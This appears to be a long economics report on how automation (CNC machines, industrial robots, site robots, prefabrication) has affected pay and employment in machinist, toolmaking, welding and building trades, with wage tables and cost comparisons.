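These are averages, relative to other occupations. Tasks could also change for reasons other than automation, so Autor and Thompson ran a second test. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, the kind computers handle best. Pay rose where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell where it predicted a loss.

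The evidence on employment is weaker. In the second test, the expected link with employment appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations whose workforces had collapsed. One of the four was lathe and milling machine operators, whose work is similar to a machinist's. The theory assumes that some work always remains for people and that sales rise by a larger percentage than prices fall, and these assumptions may not hold in a factory trade. Autor and Thompson also could not establish how much of the change in pay came from raises and how much from different people entering the job.

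The same idea applies to an electrician. If writing invoices is given a difficulty of 1, pulling cable 2, bending conduit 3 and finding faults 6, the average is 3. Software that writes the invoices raises the average for the remaining tasks to 3.7. The electrician then spends more of the day on work that only electricians can do, and should earn more per hour. A device that finds the faults instead lowers the average to 2, and a person with a few months' training could do the remaining work.

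Licensing would delay the fall in pay, because newcomers would still have to pass the test whatever the device can do. Pay might hold up for years, until employers persuaded the state to relax the rule or gave the simpler work to unlicensed helpers. Apprentices could lose out even in the favourable case, where automation takes over the easy tasks, because they often learn on those tasks.

By Autor and Thompson's measure, the average expertise of construction and repair jobs barely changed from 1980 to 2018. It rose by about 0.002 standard deviations a decade, enough to raise pay by less than 0.2% over the whole period. Real hourly pay in those jobs grew by about 1% a decade, against 6% for all workers, so something other than changes in expertise must explain most of the gap. But larger changes in single trades could cancel out in the average, and job descriptions may miss changes that a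 working electrician would notice.

Electricians' and carpenters' pay has fallen by about the same amount since 2000, relative to the median for all workers. This is despite the pay advantage of expert occupations nearly doubling between 1980 and 2018, which ought to have helped electricians more than carpenters.

### Rising pay in work that has not changed

Pay can also rise in a trade that has not been automated. The economist William Baumol pointed out in 1967 that an employer whose workers are no more productive than before still has to compete for staff with employers whose workers have become more productive.

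Suppose a plumber and a factory worker both earn $25 an hour, and fitting a boiler takes four hours. Over 25 years the factory doubles its output per worker and its pay. If plumbers still earned $25, few young people would train as plumbers, and customers would wait longer and offer more until plumbing paid something near $50. The labour for fitting a boiler would then cost $200 instead of $100, because the job still takes four hours. The labour cost per factory item would not change, because pay and output per worker both doubled.

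The plumber's real pay has risen because of automation in another job. This requires that customers keep buying as the price rises and that workers can choose the better-paid job. Some customers will stop buying repairs. When a repair costs nearly as much as a new washing machine, people throw the old one away. And if the factory doubles its output per worker by laying people off, those people may look for plumbing work. This ripple effect would push plumbers' pay down, against the Baumol effect.

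If Baumol's effect had operated fully, pay in the trades would have kept pace with pay elsewhere. It has fallen behind since 2000, so the effect was either incomplete or outweighed by something else.

### The shrinking middle

Most research on the loss of middle-paid work has counted jobs. Computers are best at routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down. These tasks were common in offices and factories, where pay was near the middle. High-paid managers and professionals did less routine work, as did low-paid cleaners and carers. As computers became cheaper, one would expect middle-paid jobs to decline and both high-paid and low-paid jobs to grow.

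Employment did shift away from middle-paid jobs. Autor reported that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. He counted craft and repair workers with production. The share of middle-paid jobs also fell from 1993 to 2010 in all 16 European countries for which he gave figures, including a fall of 10.9 percentage points in Britain.

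The European figures group building and metal trades with office clerks and drivers as middle-paid jobs, so they can't show that the trades shrank. American figures from Autor and Thompson separate these jobs better. Construction and repair jobs made up 9.2% of employment in 1980, and their share fell by about half a percentage point a decade. Production jobs, most of them less skilled than a machinist's, made up 16.6% in 1980, and their share fell by more than two points a decade.

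Autor noted in 2015 that car factories used robots to fit windscreens, while repair firms still sent a technician to replace a broken one. The difference is roughly what one would expect, because the robot repeats one movement on identical cars, while the technician has to deal with whatever car and damage turn up, as does a plumber in an old house.

Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt challenged the research in 2013. By their count, low-paid service jobs did not begin to grow as a share of employment until the 2000s, too late to fit an explanation based on computers that starts around 1980. Autor replied that every other study he knew of using modern job categories disagreed, and that Mishel and his colleagues had adjusted the data in ways that produced odd results. He considered the change in employment beyond dispute, but thought it was still unclear how much it helped to explain pay.

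The link between job growth and pay growth is weak even in Autor's figures. Between 1999 and 2007, low-paid service jobs grew faster than any others, but their real pay generally fell. His explanation, which he called a hunch, was that people who could no longer find middle-paid work had moved into these service jobs. However, pay in the middle grew more slowly than pay at the top from 1979 to 2007.

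### The pattern each mechanism would leave

The table shows what to look for in a trade's records. Pay and prices are relative to those elsewhere in the economy, and entry means the number of people starting in the trade.

Some rows are hard to tell apart. Pay falls and employment rises both when a machine takes over the hard tasks and when displaced workers arrive from other jobs. Separating the two requires knowing whether the work has become simpler or where the new recruits came from. When pay is rising, prices help identify the cause, because the price customers pay for a job should fall if machines have made the trade more productive and rise if productivity has grown elsewhere.

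| Mechanism | Pay | Employment | Entry | Price of a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take tasks, customers buy little more | Down | Down | Down | Down |
| Machines take tasks, customers buy much more | Up | Up | Up | Down |
| Machines take the easy tasks | Up | Down | Down, fewer qualify | Usually down |
| Machines take the hard tasks | Down | Up | Up, less training needed | Down |
| New tasks appear | Up | Up | Up, after retraining | No clear pattern |
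| Productivity grows in other work (Baumol) | Keeps pace | Steady or down | Steady | Up |
| Displaced workers arrive from other jobs | Down | Up | Up, often older recruits | Down |

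## What machines did to factory trades

If automation has reduced pay in any trade, the evidence should be clearest in factories, where computer-controlled machines have done part of the work of machinists, toolmakers and production welders for decades.

### Which tasks the machines took

Until the 1970s, most machinists worked from an engineering drawing and guided the cutting tool by turning wheels and levers. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how computer programs replaced those movements. Engineers at MIT built the first numerically controlled machine in the early 1950s for the US Air Force, which needed helicopter rotor parts more precise than even skilled operators could readily make. Such machines were too expensive for most firms until Japanese makers designed cheaper ones in the late 1960s. Microprocessors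 made them more flexible in the mid-1970s, and the technology became known as computer numerical control, or CNC.

A machinist with a CNC machine still decides how to clamp the metal, sets up the cutting tools, checks the first part and works out why a later one is the wrong size. Writing the program is a new task. In a small workshop one person may do all of this, but a large factory can divide the job between a programmer and an operator who mostly loads parts and watches for problems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median hourly wage in May 2025 at $32.75 for programmers, $28.24 for machinists and $24.37 for CNC operators. There were about six operators for every programmer, so dividing the job probably leaves more people below a machinist's wage than above it.

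Plant-level studies have reached different conclusions about whether CNC machines require more or less skill from workers. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw studied valve makers and reported in 2007 that plants with CNC machines finished parts faster and demanded more skill from new operators. Keefe found in 1991 that machine shops replaced machinists with unskilled machine tenders. Boustan and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right, because a plant can employ fewer machinists and still want better operators.

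CNC machines reproduce a machinist's fine control of a cutter, while industrial robots make the larger movements of welding, painting, lifting and assembly. In a typical welding cell, a worker clamps parts into a frame and the robot makes the same welds on every set. This suits a car factory with thousands of identical joints but is little help in repairing a cracked digger arm or welding a pipe in an awkward corner. People still build the frames, program the robot, inspect the welds and redo the bad ones.

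Toolmakers once marked out the shape of a die or mould on steel, then cut and filed the pieces until they fitted. Design software now turns a three-dimensional model into instructions for a CNC machine, which does most of the cutting. Toolmakers still do the final fitting and polishing, test the tool in a press and repair it when it wears.

The new machines also need maintenance. While production jobs fell 31% between 2000 and 2025, the number of people who install and maintain industrial machinery rose 43%, from 379,000 to 541,000. Most of them are industrial machinery mechanics, whose median wage of $31.02 an hour is higher than a machinist's.

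### Jobs and pay since 2000

The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer surveys for 2000 and May 2025. Changes of a few percent mean little because the survey's methods and job codes changed in between.

| Occupation | Employees, 2000 | Employees, 2025 | Change in jobs | Median hourly pay, 2000 | Median hourly pay, 2025 | Real change in pay, CPI-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists | 420,320 | 287,050 | −32% | $14.78 | $28.24 | +2% |
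| Toolmakers | 131,080 | 56,930 | −57% | $19.76 | $30.79 | −17% |
| Welders | 413,720 | 416,210 | +1% | $13.13 | $25.84 | +5% |
| Welding-machine operators | 69,670 | 31,600 | −55% | $13.09 | $23.04 | −6% |
| CNC operators | 162,360 | 169,450 | +4% | $13.17 | $24.37 | −1% |
| CNC programmers | 22,460 | 28,500 | +27% | $17.70 | $32.75 | −1% |

Machinists lost jobs at almost the same rate as production workers overall, and the real pay of those who remained hardly changed. The number of less skilled workers who run a single type of lathe, drill, milling machine or grinder fell far more, by 68%, from 315,000 to 101,000. Some of these changes may be relabelling, since an employer could call the same person a machinist or a CNC operator. The combined number of machinists, CNC operators and programmers fell by 20%.

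Trades pay has roughly kept up with prices except among toolmakers, whose real pay fell by 17% using the CPI-U, 11% using the chained CPI and 9% using the PCE index. The 2000 survey collected wages in broad bands, so toolmakers' true median pay that year could have been as low as $17.00, the bottom of its band. Even in that case, their real pay fell by 3% using the CPI-U.

Toolmakers also lost much of their pay advantage over other factory workers. Their mean wage was 58% above the mean for all production workers in 2000 but 30% above it in 2025. Machinists' advantage fell from 19% to 15%, while welders' stayed at 10%. The loss of low-paid jobs explains part of these declines, because it raised the average for production workers. For example, the number of sewing machine operators, who earned a mean of $8.39 an hour in 2000, fell from 362,000 to 105,000.

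Welders' employment and pay held steady, while the number of welding-machine operators fell by more than half. This is roughly what we would expect if robots took over the repetitive welds. But many welders work on buildings, pipelines and repairs, so factories could have lost welding jobs even though the total number of welders stayed steady.

### CNC machines and factory jobs

To find out what CNC machines did to employment, Boustan and colleagues compared seven American metalworking industries that relied on different tools. Lathes went over to computer control early and grinding machines late, so an industry with many lathes faced the change sooner. They measured each industry's exposure as follows:

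exposure = sum, over all tool types, of (tool's share of the industry's machines in 1958 × CNC share of that tool's exports since 1971)

If an industry's machines are half lathes and half presses by value, and 60% of exported lathes and 10% of exported presses have been CNC, the industry's exposure to CNC is 35%. The export figures come from Japan, Germany and Italy, so American factories' decisions have little effect on the measure. By 1990 exposure had reached 38% in aircraft manufacturing but only about 25% in car manufacturing.

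| Outcome in an industry | Change with 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +9% |
| Production jobs | −11% |
| Jobs for people with no more than a high-school education | −14% to −21% |
| Jobs for college graduates | +19% |
| All jobs | −6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The loss of production jobs held up in every variation that Boustan and colleagues tried. The gain for graduates disappeared when they left out the precision instruments industry. With only seven industries, a single one can change a result. The 2022 version, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, reported that total employment rose, but the revised paper found no clear change. The abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* (2025) mentions only the loss of production jobs.

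Most workers who lost metalworking jobs seem to have found other work nearby. The study also covered 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1970 to 2000. CNC machines accounted for about two-thirds of the average zone's fall in metalworking employment, but jobs in other kinds of manufacturing and in shops and wholesalers made up the loss. Some workers also went back to college. Employment fell only among non-union workers, at a time when unions represented 45% of metalworkers. For example, when General Motors brought CNC machines into its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in the 1980s, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees.

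This is good evidence that CNC machines reduced the number of production jobs, but much weaker evidence about trades pay since 2000. The estimates cover jobs rather than hourly wages, so a machinist who moved to a plastics factory counts as employed whether the new job paid more or less. The local comparison also ends in 2000.

### Robots and pay

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo produced the best-known estimates of robots' effect on American wages. They calculated how many robots each commuting zone was likely to have received, based on its mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. Using European figures reduces the risk that the estimates reflect a purely American problem that both cut jobs and led firms to buy robots. Zones that later received many robots had not been doing worse than other zones between 1970 and 1990.

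From 1993 to 2007, American industry added about one robot for every thousand workers. In a commuting zone with that increase, hourly pay was 0.77% lower and the share of people in work was 0.39 percentage points lower than in a zone that received no robots. Cheaper goods benefit people across the country, which offsets part of the local loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for this with a model of trade between zones and estimated that pay fell by 0.42% nationally.

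That figure is an average over all workers, so the loss for those whose tasks robots took over could be much larger. If those workers earned a tenth of all pay and bore the whole loss, their pay would have fallen by about 4%. Most of the job losses were in routine manual work, including machining, assembly, material handling and welding. Among people without a college degree, pay fell at every level up to the 85th percentile, a range that includes many skilled tradespeople. But the pay estimates are grouped by education, not trade, so they also include cooks and shop workers in the same towns.

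*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2019) uses Danish records that link workers to their employers and to the robots those employers bought. After buying robots, firms produced more, laid off production workers and hired engineers and technicians. According to lecture slides by Heckman (2023), the average firm's sales rose by about 20% and its total wage bill by 8%, so wages as a share of sales fell by about a tenth.

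Humlum then estimated the effect of robots on the whole Danish economy, using a model in which workers can change occupation. In a later version of the paper, Humlum estimated that robots had raised average real wages by 0.8% but lowered those of production workers by 5.4%. Older production workers lost the most, because younger ones benefited more from being able to move into technical jobs.

### Why the estimates differ

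Robots appear to lower average pay in the American study. In Humlum's Danish study, they appear to raise average pay, but they lower production workers' pay.

Studies of individual firms tend to be more favourable because successful firms take customers from their rivals. Suppose two workshops each employ 100 people and make 1,000 parts a week. One buys robots that cut the labour needed for each part by 30%, lowers its price and sells 1,500 parts, so it needs 105 workers. The other's sales fall to 600 parts, and it keeps only 60 workers. A study of the workshop with robots would find that employment rose by 5%, and comparing it with its rival would make the effect of robots seem even more positive. Together, the two workshops have lost 35 of their 200 jobs.

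In a model by Mileni Munari, large, productive firms automate most because they can spread the fixed cost over more output. Machinists in small firms that never bought a robot may therefore be most at risk.

Comparisons between areas capture losses at nearby rival firms and the effect on local businesses when laid-off workers spend less. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment in construction and retail too. But such comparisons can't measure gains that spread evenly across the country, so their national estimate depends on their model's assumptions.

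Robots may also have affected workers differently from CNC machines. CNC machines were used on metal decades before other materials, so displaced metalworkers could move to industries that the machines had not reached. Robots spread when unions were much weaker. Around 2010, only about 10% of workers in the American metal industry were union members. Research cited by Boustan and colleagues found that in Germany and Japan, where unions and job protection are stronger, robots either did not change total employment or increased it. Pay can still fall for some factory workers even when total employment does not.

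The estimated effects of robots also depend on the period studied. When Acemoglu and Restrepo moved the end of their study period from 2007 to 2014, the effect on employment became about 40% smaller and the effect on pay about 40% larger. They suggest that pay kept falling in the affected areas and that this brought back some of the jobs. Research that stops a few years after robots are introduced could therefore understate the loss of pay.

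### Imports from China

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American factories soon faced much more competition from Chinese goods. A trade's records can show the same fall in pay and jobs from imports as from automation, because machinists lose work when a factory closes, even though no robots replace them.

Imports probably eliminated more jobs than robots did. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the rise in Chinese imports lowered the share of people in work by about one percentage point in the affected areas, two and a half times the effect of robots. These are local effects, so they don't show how much of the national decline in factory jobs each caused.

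Researchers separate the effects of robots and imports by comparing areas that faced similar import competition but had different numbers of robots. This works because robots and imports affected different industries most. Car makers had 38% of American robots, whereas imports from China and other developing countries competed most with industries such as textiles and plastics. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added Chinese imports and the decline of routine jobs to their calculation, the estimated effect of robots on pay stayed at about 0.77%. Boustan and colleagues also found that allowing for trade with China and Mexico barely changed their local results for CNC machines.

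These checks make it unlikely that the measured effect of robots is really due to Chinese imports. They are less useful for a single trade, because they average over everyone in an area. Foreign competition can also push a factory to automate, in which case both causes contribute to the same lost job.

Since 2000, the number of CNC operators has risen by 4%, while the number of people running a single type of older machine (a lathe, drill, milling machine or grinder) has fallen by 68%. Imports should reduce both numbers, so competition from China can't easily explain such a large difference. Automation probably caused much of it, although changes in job titles may have exaggerated it. The 32% fall in machinists' jobs could easily have come from either imports or automation.

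The causes are especially hard to separate for toolmakers. Software and CNC machines took over much of their work, but factories can also buy moulds from abroad. Factories employed about 150,000 people to run moulding and casting machines in 2025, compared with 158,000 in 2000, so demand for moulds probably did not collapse. Faster toolmaking and imported moulds are both plausible reasons for the decline.

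International comparisons also give some reason to doubt that automation alone caused the loss of American factory jobs. The United States lags behind other high-wage economies in making and using machine tools, according to *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025), a report from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. If automation were the main cause, one might expect the heaviest users of machine tools to have lost the most factory jobs. The comparison is only suggestive, because a country that has lost factories to imports will also buy fewer machines.

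### Skilled trades or routine production workers?

The evidence for lower pay is strongest for routine production workers. *The effects of automation on worker wages* (Madon, 2025) cites Dutch research in which blue-collar workers earned less and were less likely to be employed if their routine tasks were directly affected by automation. According to Aarhus BSS's *How new technologies are impacting the labour market*, the economist Daisuke Adachi combined Japanese robot data with American employment data and found that mass production and heavy warehouse work were particularly exposed to robots.

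None of these estimates isolates the pay of machinists, toolmakers or skilled welders. Humlum's production workers range from welders to assemblers, and skilled technicians are in the same category as the engineers whom firms hired after buying robots. A toolmaker who learns to program robots might therefore move from the group that lost pay to the group that gained. Skilled production workers could have lost more or less than the group's average of 5.4%.

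Wage surveys have a different weakness, because they record the pay of current machinists but not former ones. Suppose 100 machinists earn $28 an hour. Over some years, 32 lose their jobs and find other work at $22, while the other 68 get a real raise to $28.60. The survey shows that machinists' pay rose by 2%, but the average pay of the original 100 fell by about 5%. Many machinists' jobs disappeared when their holders retired, so the actual loss may have been smaller. Still, Madon reports evidence that workers who kept jobs at their original plants benefited from automation, while pay fell substantially for those who had to change jobs.

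Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) focus on losses of this kind in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, a follow-up to their study of 500 groups of American workers. They argue that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs that pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract. For example, a machinist might earn $35 an hour at a car plant but only $26 at other local firms. A machine that does the work for $30 an hour would save the plant money, even though it costs more than the machinist's time is worth elsewhere. If the machinist then moved to one of the other firms, he or she would lose $9 an hour.

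One study estimates that the jobs automation eliminated had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. Within the groups most exposed to automation, pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, a range that probably includes many skilled factory workers without degrees. Automation explained 52% of the growth in pay inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016, and the loss of these better-paying jobs accounted for about a fifth of automation's contribution. The study has since appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, according to *Study*, an MIT news article.

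This is the best available reason to think that automation hurt skilled factory workers as well as assemblers. It is indirect, because the study's groups, like those in the earlier study, are not trades. The extra pay that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe also excludes any premium for scarce skills. A machinist who earns $35 an hour because few people can do the work could move to another firm that needs the same skill without a large pay cut.

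Automation has therefore probably lowered the earnings of some skilled factory workers, mainly those who lost good jobs and had to take worse ones. The evidence does not show a general fall in the real pay of people still working as machinists or welders. Toolmakers' real pay did fall, whichever official price index one uses, but they make up only about one in thirteen workers in the three factory trades, and imports may have caused part of the fall.

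## What machines and software do in building and repair work

American construction workers appear to produce no more per head than they did 50 years ago, and possibly a good deal less. This suggests that machines have not taken over much of the work of carpenters and electricians. When a machine takes over a worker's tasks in a factory, output per worker usually rises, and the same should happen on building sites.

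### Fifty years without faster building

Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per worker in construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added is a firm's revenue minus its spending on materials and outside services, adjusted here for construction prices. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline*, which draws on a later version of the paper, puts the fall at more than 30%. Economy-wide output per worker doubled over the same period. According to the NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*, car makers' output rose from 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 to around 25 by 2020, while homebuilders' productivity is now close to its 1930s level.

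The size of the decline in construction productivity depends heavily on the price index used. From 1970 the official index for construction rose by 5.47% a year, compared with 3.37% for the whole economy. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index instead, construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity elsewhere.

The choice of price index greatly affects measured productivity. If a builder's value added per worker doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 while measured construction prices also double, measured productivity is flat. But if part of the price rise paid for better insulation and wiring, and a house of unchanged quality costs only 60% more, productivity has risen by 25%.

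Goolsbee and Syverson looked for other reasons why construction prices might have risen so fast. The price of builders' materials rose about as fast as other prices, pay grew only slightly faster than in other industries, and profit margins barely widened. The two main remaining possibilities are that builders need more labour and materials for each building than they used to, or that the price index misses improvements in quality.

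Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, estimated how much quality improvement the index misses. Their highest estimate, according to the Richmond Fed, was 0.5 percentage points a year. With that and some smaller corrections, productivity would be roughly flat instead of falling, but its growth would still be nearly two points a year below that of the overall economy.

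Counting houses or hours avoids the price index. The first two rows below come from Goolsbee and Syverson. The third comes from *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025), which compares a federal study from the 1960s with modern estimating guides, the handbooks builders use to price jobs.

| Physical measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Single-family houses built per employee per year | 2.63 (1990–94) | 2.35 (2016–20) |
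| Flats built per employee per year | 10.6 (1990–94) | 10.0 (2016–20) |
| Hours of labour per 100 square feet of house | 85 (1962) | 86.5 (recent) |

The average house grew from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020, so counting houses understates what builders produce. Floor area per employee in single-family building rose by about 0.5% a year from 1990 to 2020. That is the most favourable of these measures and a quarter of the growth rate for the whole economy.

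The counts per employee also leave out subcontractors, who include many of the plumbers, electricians and carpenters on a site. A builder who lays off ten carpenters and hires a carpentry firm therefore appears to become more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) reports that productivity growth is typically lower, and often much lower, when the measure includes subcontractors' hours.

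Some recent productivity figures are probably too high because they leave out subcontractors' hours. Output per hour in the construction of industrial buildings rose by 45.7% in 2023 and 16.0% in 2024, as output rose sharply and the builders' own hours hardly changed. The electricians who wired those plants mostly worked for other firms. Productivity in road and bridge building fell in the same two years, and productivity in the construction of flats fell by 12.8% in 2024.

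The evidence on productivity in individual tasks is mixed. Potter cites a study by Goodrum of 200 construction tasks, in which productivity rose on average between 1976 and 1998. Potter also compared 40 tasks in 1954, 1985 and 2003 and found no average improvement. The tasks have also changed. A crew framing a wall today has to fit more metal ties to resist wind and earthquakes, so it may work faster and still finish fewer walls.

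### Why builders did not speed up

*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D’Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) extends the count of homes built per construction worker back to 1900. The number was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell. At times during the rise, it grew faster than the number of cars made per car worker.

D'Amico and colleagues attribute the decline to local land-use rules, which spread at about the time it began. In their model, a large project is less likely to win approval than a small one, so builders propose small projects. Firms stay small too, because a hundred sites of two houses each are harder to supervise than two sites of a hundred houses each. Small firms then have little reason to invest in new methods, because they can spread the cost over only a few houses.

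Two-fifths of workers in new single-family construction are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. If firm size itself causes half of that gap, homebuilding would be about 60% more productive with the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturing.

The direct link with regulation is weaker. Moving from rules as strict as Atlanta's to rules as strict as San Francisco's is associated with a fall of a little over 5% in revenue per construction employee. Large builders may also subcontract more of the work, which would exaggerate their advantage. The problem extends beyond the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries with data. Land-use rules are probably one cause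 among several. Potter puts more weight on the work itself, since sites, soils and local codes differ and builders rarely repeat the same operation thousands of times.

### What flat productivity implies for displacement

The number of building workers a country needs follows from a simple identity:

workers needed = amount of building × hours of work per unit of building ÷ hours each person works

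Machines displace building workers by cutting the hours of work needed per unit built. For houses, those hours are about the same as in 1962, so large changes in the number of building workers since then must come mainly from changes in how much the country builds.

This rules out a large net loss of work to machines, but individual tasks could still have disappeared. An electrician might once have needed 100 hours to wire a house. If better tools cut that to 70 hours, but air conditioning and extra circuits added 30, the total would be unchanged even though 30% of the old work had gone. The electrician's pay would then depend on whether the new work needed more skill than the work it replaced.

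Automation should make a trade's work cheaper relative to other goods, but building has become more expensive. This fits Baumol's account of rising costs in work that machines have not changed, though stricter regulation would also raise prices.

The productivity figures mostly cover new construction and give little information about repair work, such as servicing furnaces or clearing drains.

### Factory-built parts and quicker fittings

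Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory, where a crew can use fixed equipment to build wall panels or whole rooms. This shifts hours of framing from site carpenters to factory assemblers, who need less training. In the United States, however, prefabricated homes fell from about a third of new housing at their peak in the 1960s to 5%, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024*.

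Factory building saves labour but adds other costs. A room that travels by lorry needs extra structure, and workers must join the pieces on site. Labour makes up about half the cost of constructing a house, so a factory that saves a fifth of the labour cuts the total by 10%. If transport, stronger frames and connectors add 10%, the builder saves nothing. Transport also limits each factory to customers within about a day's drive. Potter notes that the country builds only around a million single-family homes a year, compared with 15 million cars sold.

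Smaller parts have also changed site work, though less noticeably. PEX is a flexible plastic pipe that bends around corners, so a plumber makes fewer joints than with rigid copper and doesn't have to solder them. It is cheaper and simpler to install, and plumbers' unions have lobbied against changes to building codes that would allow it. Their concern makes sense, because soldering is one of the skills that separate a plumber from a handy homeowner. But the number of plumbing jobs has not fallen since 2000, perhaps because much of the work is planning pipe runs, meeting the code and repairing existing plumbing.

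Lift installers have successfully resisted labour-saving methods. Potter describes a powerful union that opposes prefabrication and other such methods. The installers' median pay rose from $22.78 an hour in 2000 to $52.84 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a real gain of 24% by the CPI-U. Their number fell only from 25,100 to 23,790. Scarce skills may explain as much of the pay gain as the union's resistance, but no other trade in this account has done nearly as well.

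### Robots on site

Most site robots do one task. Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency* (2025) cites an evaluation that compared each of ten site robots with the usual method on real projects. The table shows five of the ten.

| Task and project | Usual labour | Labour with the robot | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling overhead holes, health centre in Phoenix | 1,912 hours | 509 hours | +6% |
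| Marking 600 survey points, pool complex in Copenhagen | Two workers, 57 hours | 5.5 hours | −84% |
| Tying steel reinforcing bars, bridge in Louisiana | Six workers | Two workers | −29% |
| Finishing drywall joints, California | Five workers | Six to eight workers, half the time | −8% |
| Lifting scaffold parts, 20-level tower | Ten workers | Four workers | −33% |

Costs fell by an average of 13% across all ten robots, but four of them made the job more expensive. The robot makers and contractors supplied the data, and some of the savings are projections of what a robot would have done. Contractors who volunteer for such a study also tend to have projects that suit the machine.

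In the table, the drilling robot cut labour by nearly three-quarters but still raised the cost. Mechanical, electrical and plumbing crews had each drilled their own holes, whereas one operator with a robot could drill for all three. The robot took over a tiring, dusty job that needs little of the crews' training, while the crews still hung the pipes and cables from the holes.

A drywall-finishing robot displaced almost no workers. It sprays and sands joint compound, while skilled finishers prepare the surface and do the corners. The company employed union finishers alongside its machines. Much of the time saved came from a faster-drying technique, and the robot's method wasted 50% more material than the usual one.

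The rebar robot replaced more people, but it needs a flat grid of bars, a deck of at least 900 square metres and rails to run along. On a data-centre floor full of columns, it would have removed only a third of the workers' bending, compared with 72% on the bridge.

Manufacturers report large savings from layout robots, which print the positions of walls and doors on a bare floor. *Construction Robotics by the Numbers*, a blog post by BuildOps, which sells software to contractors, describes a job on which HP's robot cut the time from 348 hours for a two-person crew to 44 hours for one worker, and the total cost fell by 61%.

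An independent trial of the same robot had less favourable results. Caputo, Ammar and Johnson (2024), in *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout*, used it to mark walls, windows and doors in a closed room of about nine square metres, and timed the set-up and waiting as well as the printing. They concluded that technical inefficiencies can make a job take longer, depending on the application. It was also hard to keep people safely out of the robot's way because it chose its own path. The small room put the robot at a disadvantage, since it is designed for large open floors, where one set-up serves hours of printing. Together, the two results suggest that layout robots will take work on big commercial projects well before they do in houses.

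Machines of all kinds still account for a small part of building costs. According to the Goldman Sachs analysis, their share rose from 4% in 1948 to 12% in 1968, then fell to 10% in the 1970s and has stayed near that level. The maker of the rebar robot preferred to rent out its machines by the week because it thought the market was too immature for contractors to buy them.

Some of the trades that robots are designed for have shrunk sharply. Between 2000 and 2025, the number of drywall tapers working for American employers fell from 35,440 to 12,840, and the number of rebar workers fell from 27,010 to 13,800. Robots can't account for losses on that scale, because they either work beside a full crew or work only on large flat decks. Contractors may have moved the work to self-employed crews, whom the survey behind these figures does not count, or given it to general labourers.

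### When a robot pays for itself

A contractor deciding whether to rent a robot can start with one division:

break-even labour cost per hour = cost of the machine ÷ hours of labour saved

On the Phoenix project, the robot saved about 1,400 hours of labour but raised costs by 6% in a comparison that valued labour at $30 an hour. That rise implies roughly three months' rental at $15,000 a month, or $45,000, so the robot would have broken even with labour at about $32 an hour. An electrician on the median wage of $30.38 costs an employer about $43 an hour if benefits make up 30% of labour costs, and at that rate the robot would have saved money.

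Idle time affects the cost as much as wages do. At 500 holes a day, the robot needed only 20 working days to drill the 10,000 holes. If the contractor could have cleared the floors in advance and returned the robot after a month, the cost would have fallen by nearly half.

General-purpose robots, including humanoid ones, are supposed to solve this problem by moving to another task when the first runs out. Their early paid work was in warehouses and factories. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, began moving plastic boxes in a Georgia warehouse in 2024. The floors there are flat, the boxes are alike and the robot repeats the same route all day, whereas an electrician has to deal with ladders, half-finished floors, live circuits and cables behind walls that someone else built.

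The next table is based on a hypothetical robot that costs $40,000 a year, including repairs and software, and works at half a person's speed in both places. On site it needs half of one worker's attention. That assumption favors the robot, because the robots in the ten-project comparison generally each needed an operator nearby.

| Cost per useful hour | Factory | Building site |
|---|---|---|
| Useful hours a year | 4,000 | 1,000 |
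| Machine | $10 | $40 |
| Supervision | $4 | $22 |
| Moving and setting up | $1 | $11 |
| Total | $15 | $73 |
| **Cost of doing one hour of a person's work** | **about $31** | **about $145** |

A fair comparison also has to allow for people's unproductive time. If an electrician spends 80% of paid hours on useful work, the $43 becomes $54 per useful hour. The factory robot costs well under $54 per useful hour, and the site robot costs nearly three times that.

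Even if the robot were free, supervision and set-up on site would cost about $65 for the amount of work a person does in an hour, so its price won't matter much until it becomes faster or needs less help. If it matched a person's speed and one worker could supervise ten robots, it would cost about $55 an hour on site, almost exactly the same as the electrician. When a company announces a robot for the trades, the useful figures are its speed, how many robots one worker can supervise, and how many hours a week it does useful work for a paying customer.

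### Software and AI assistants

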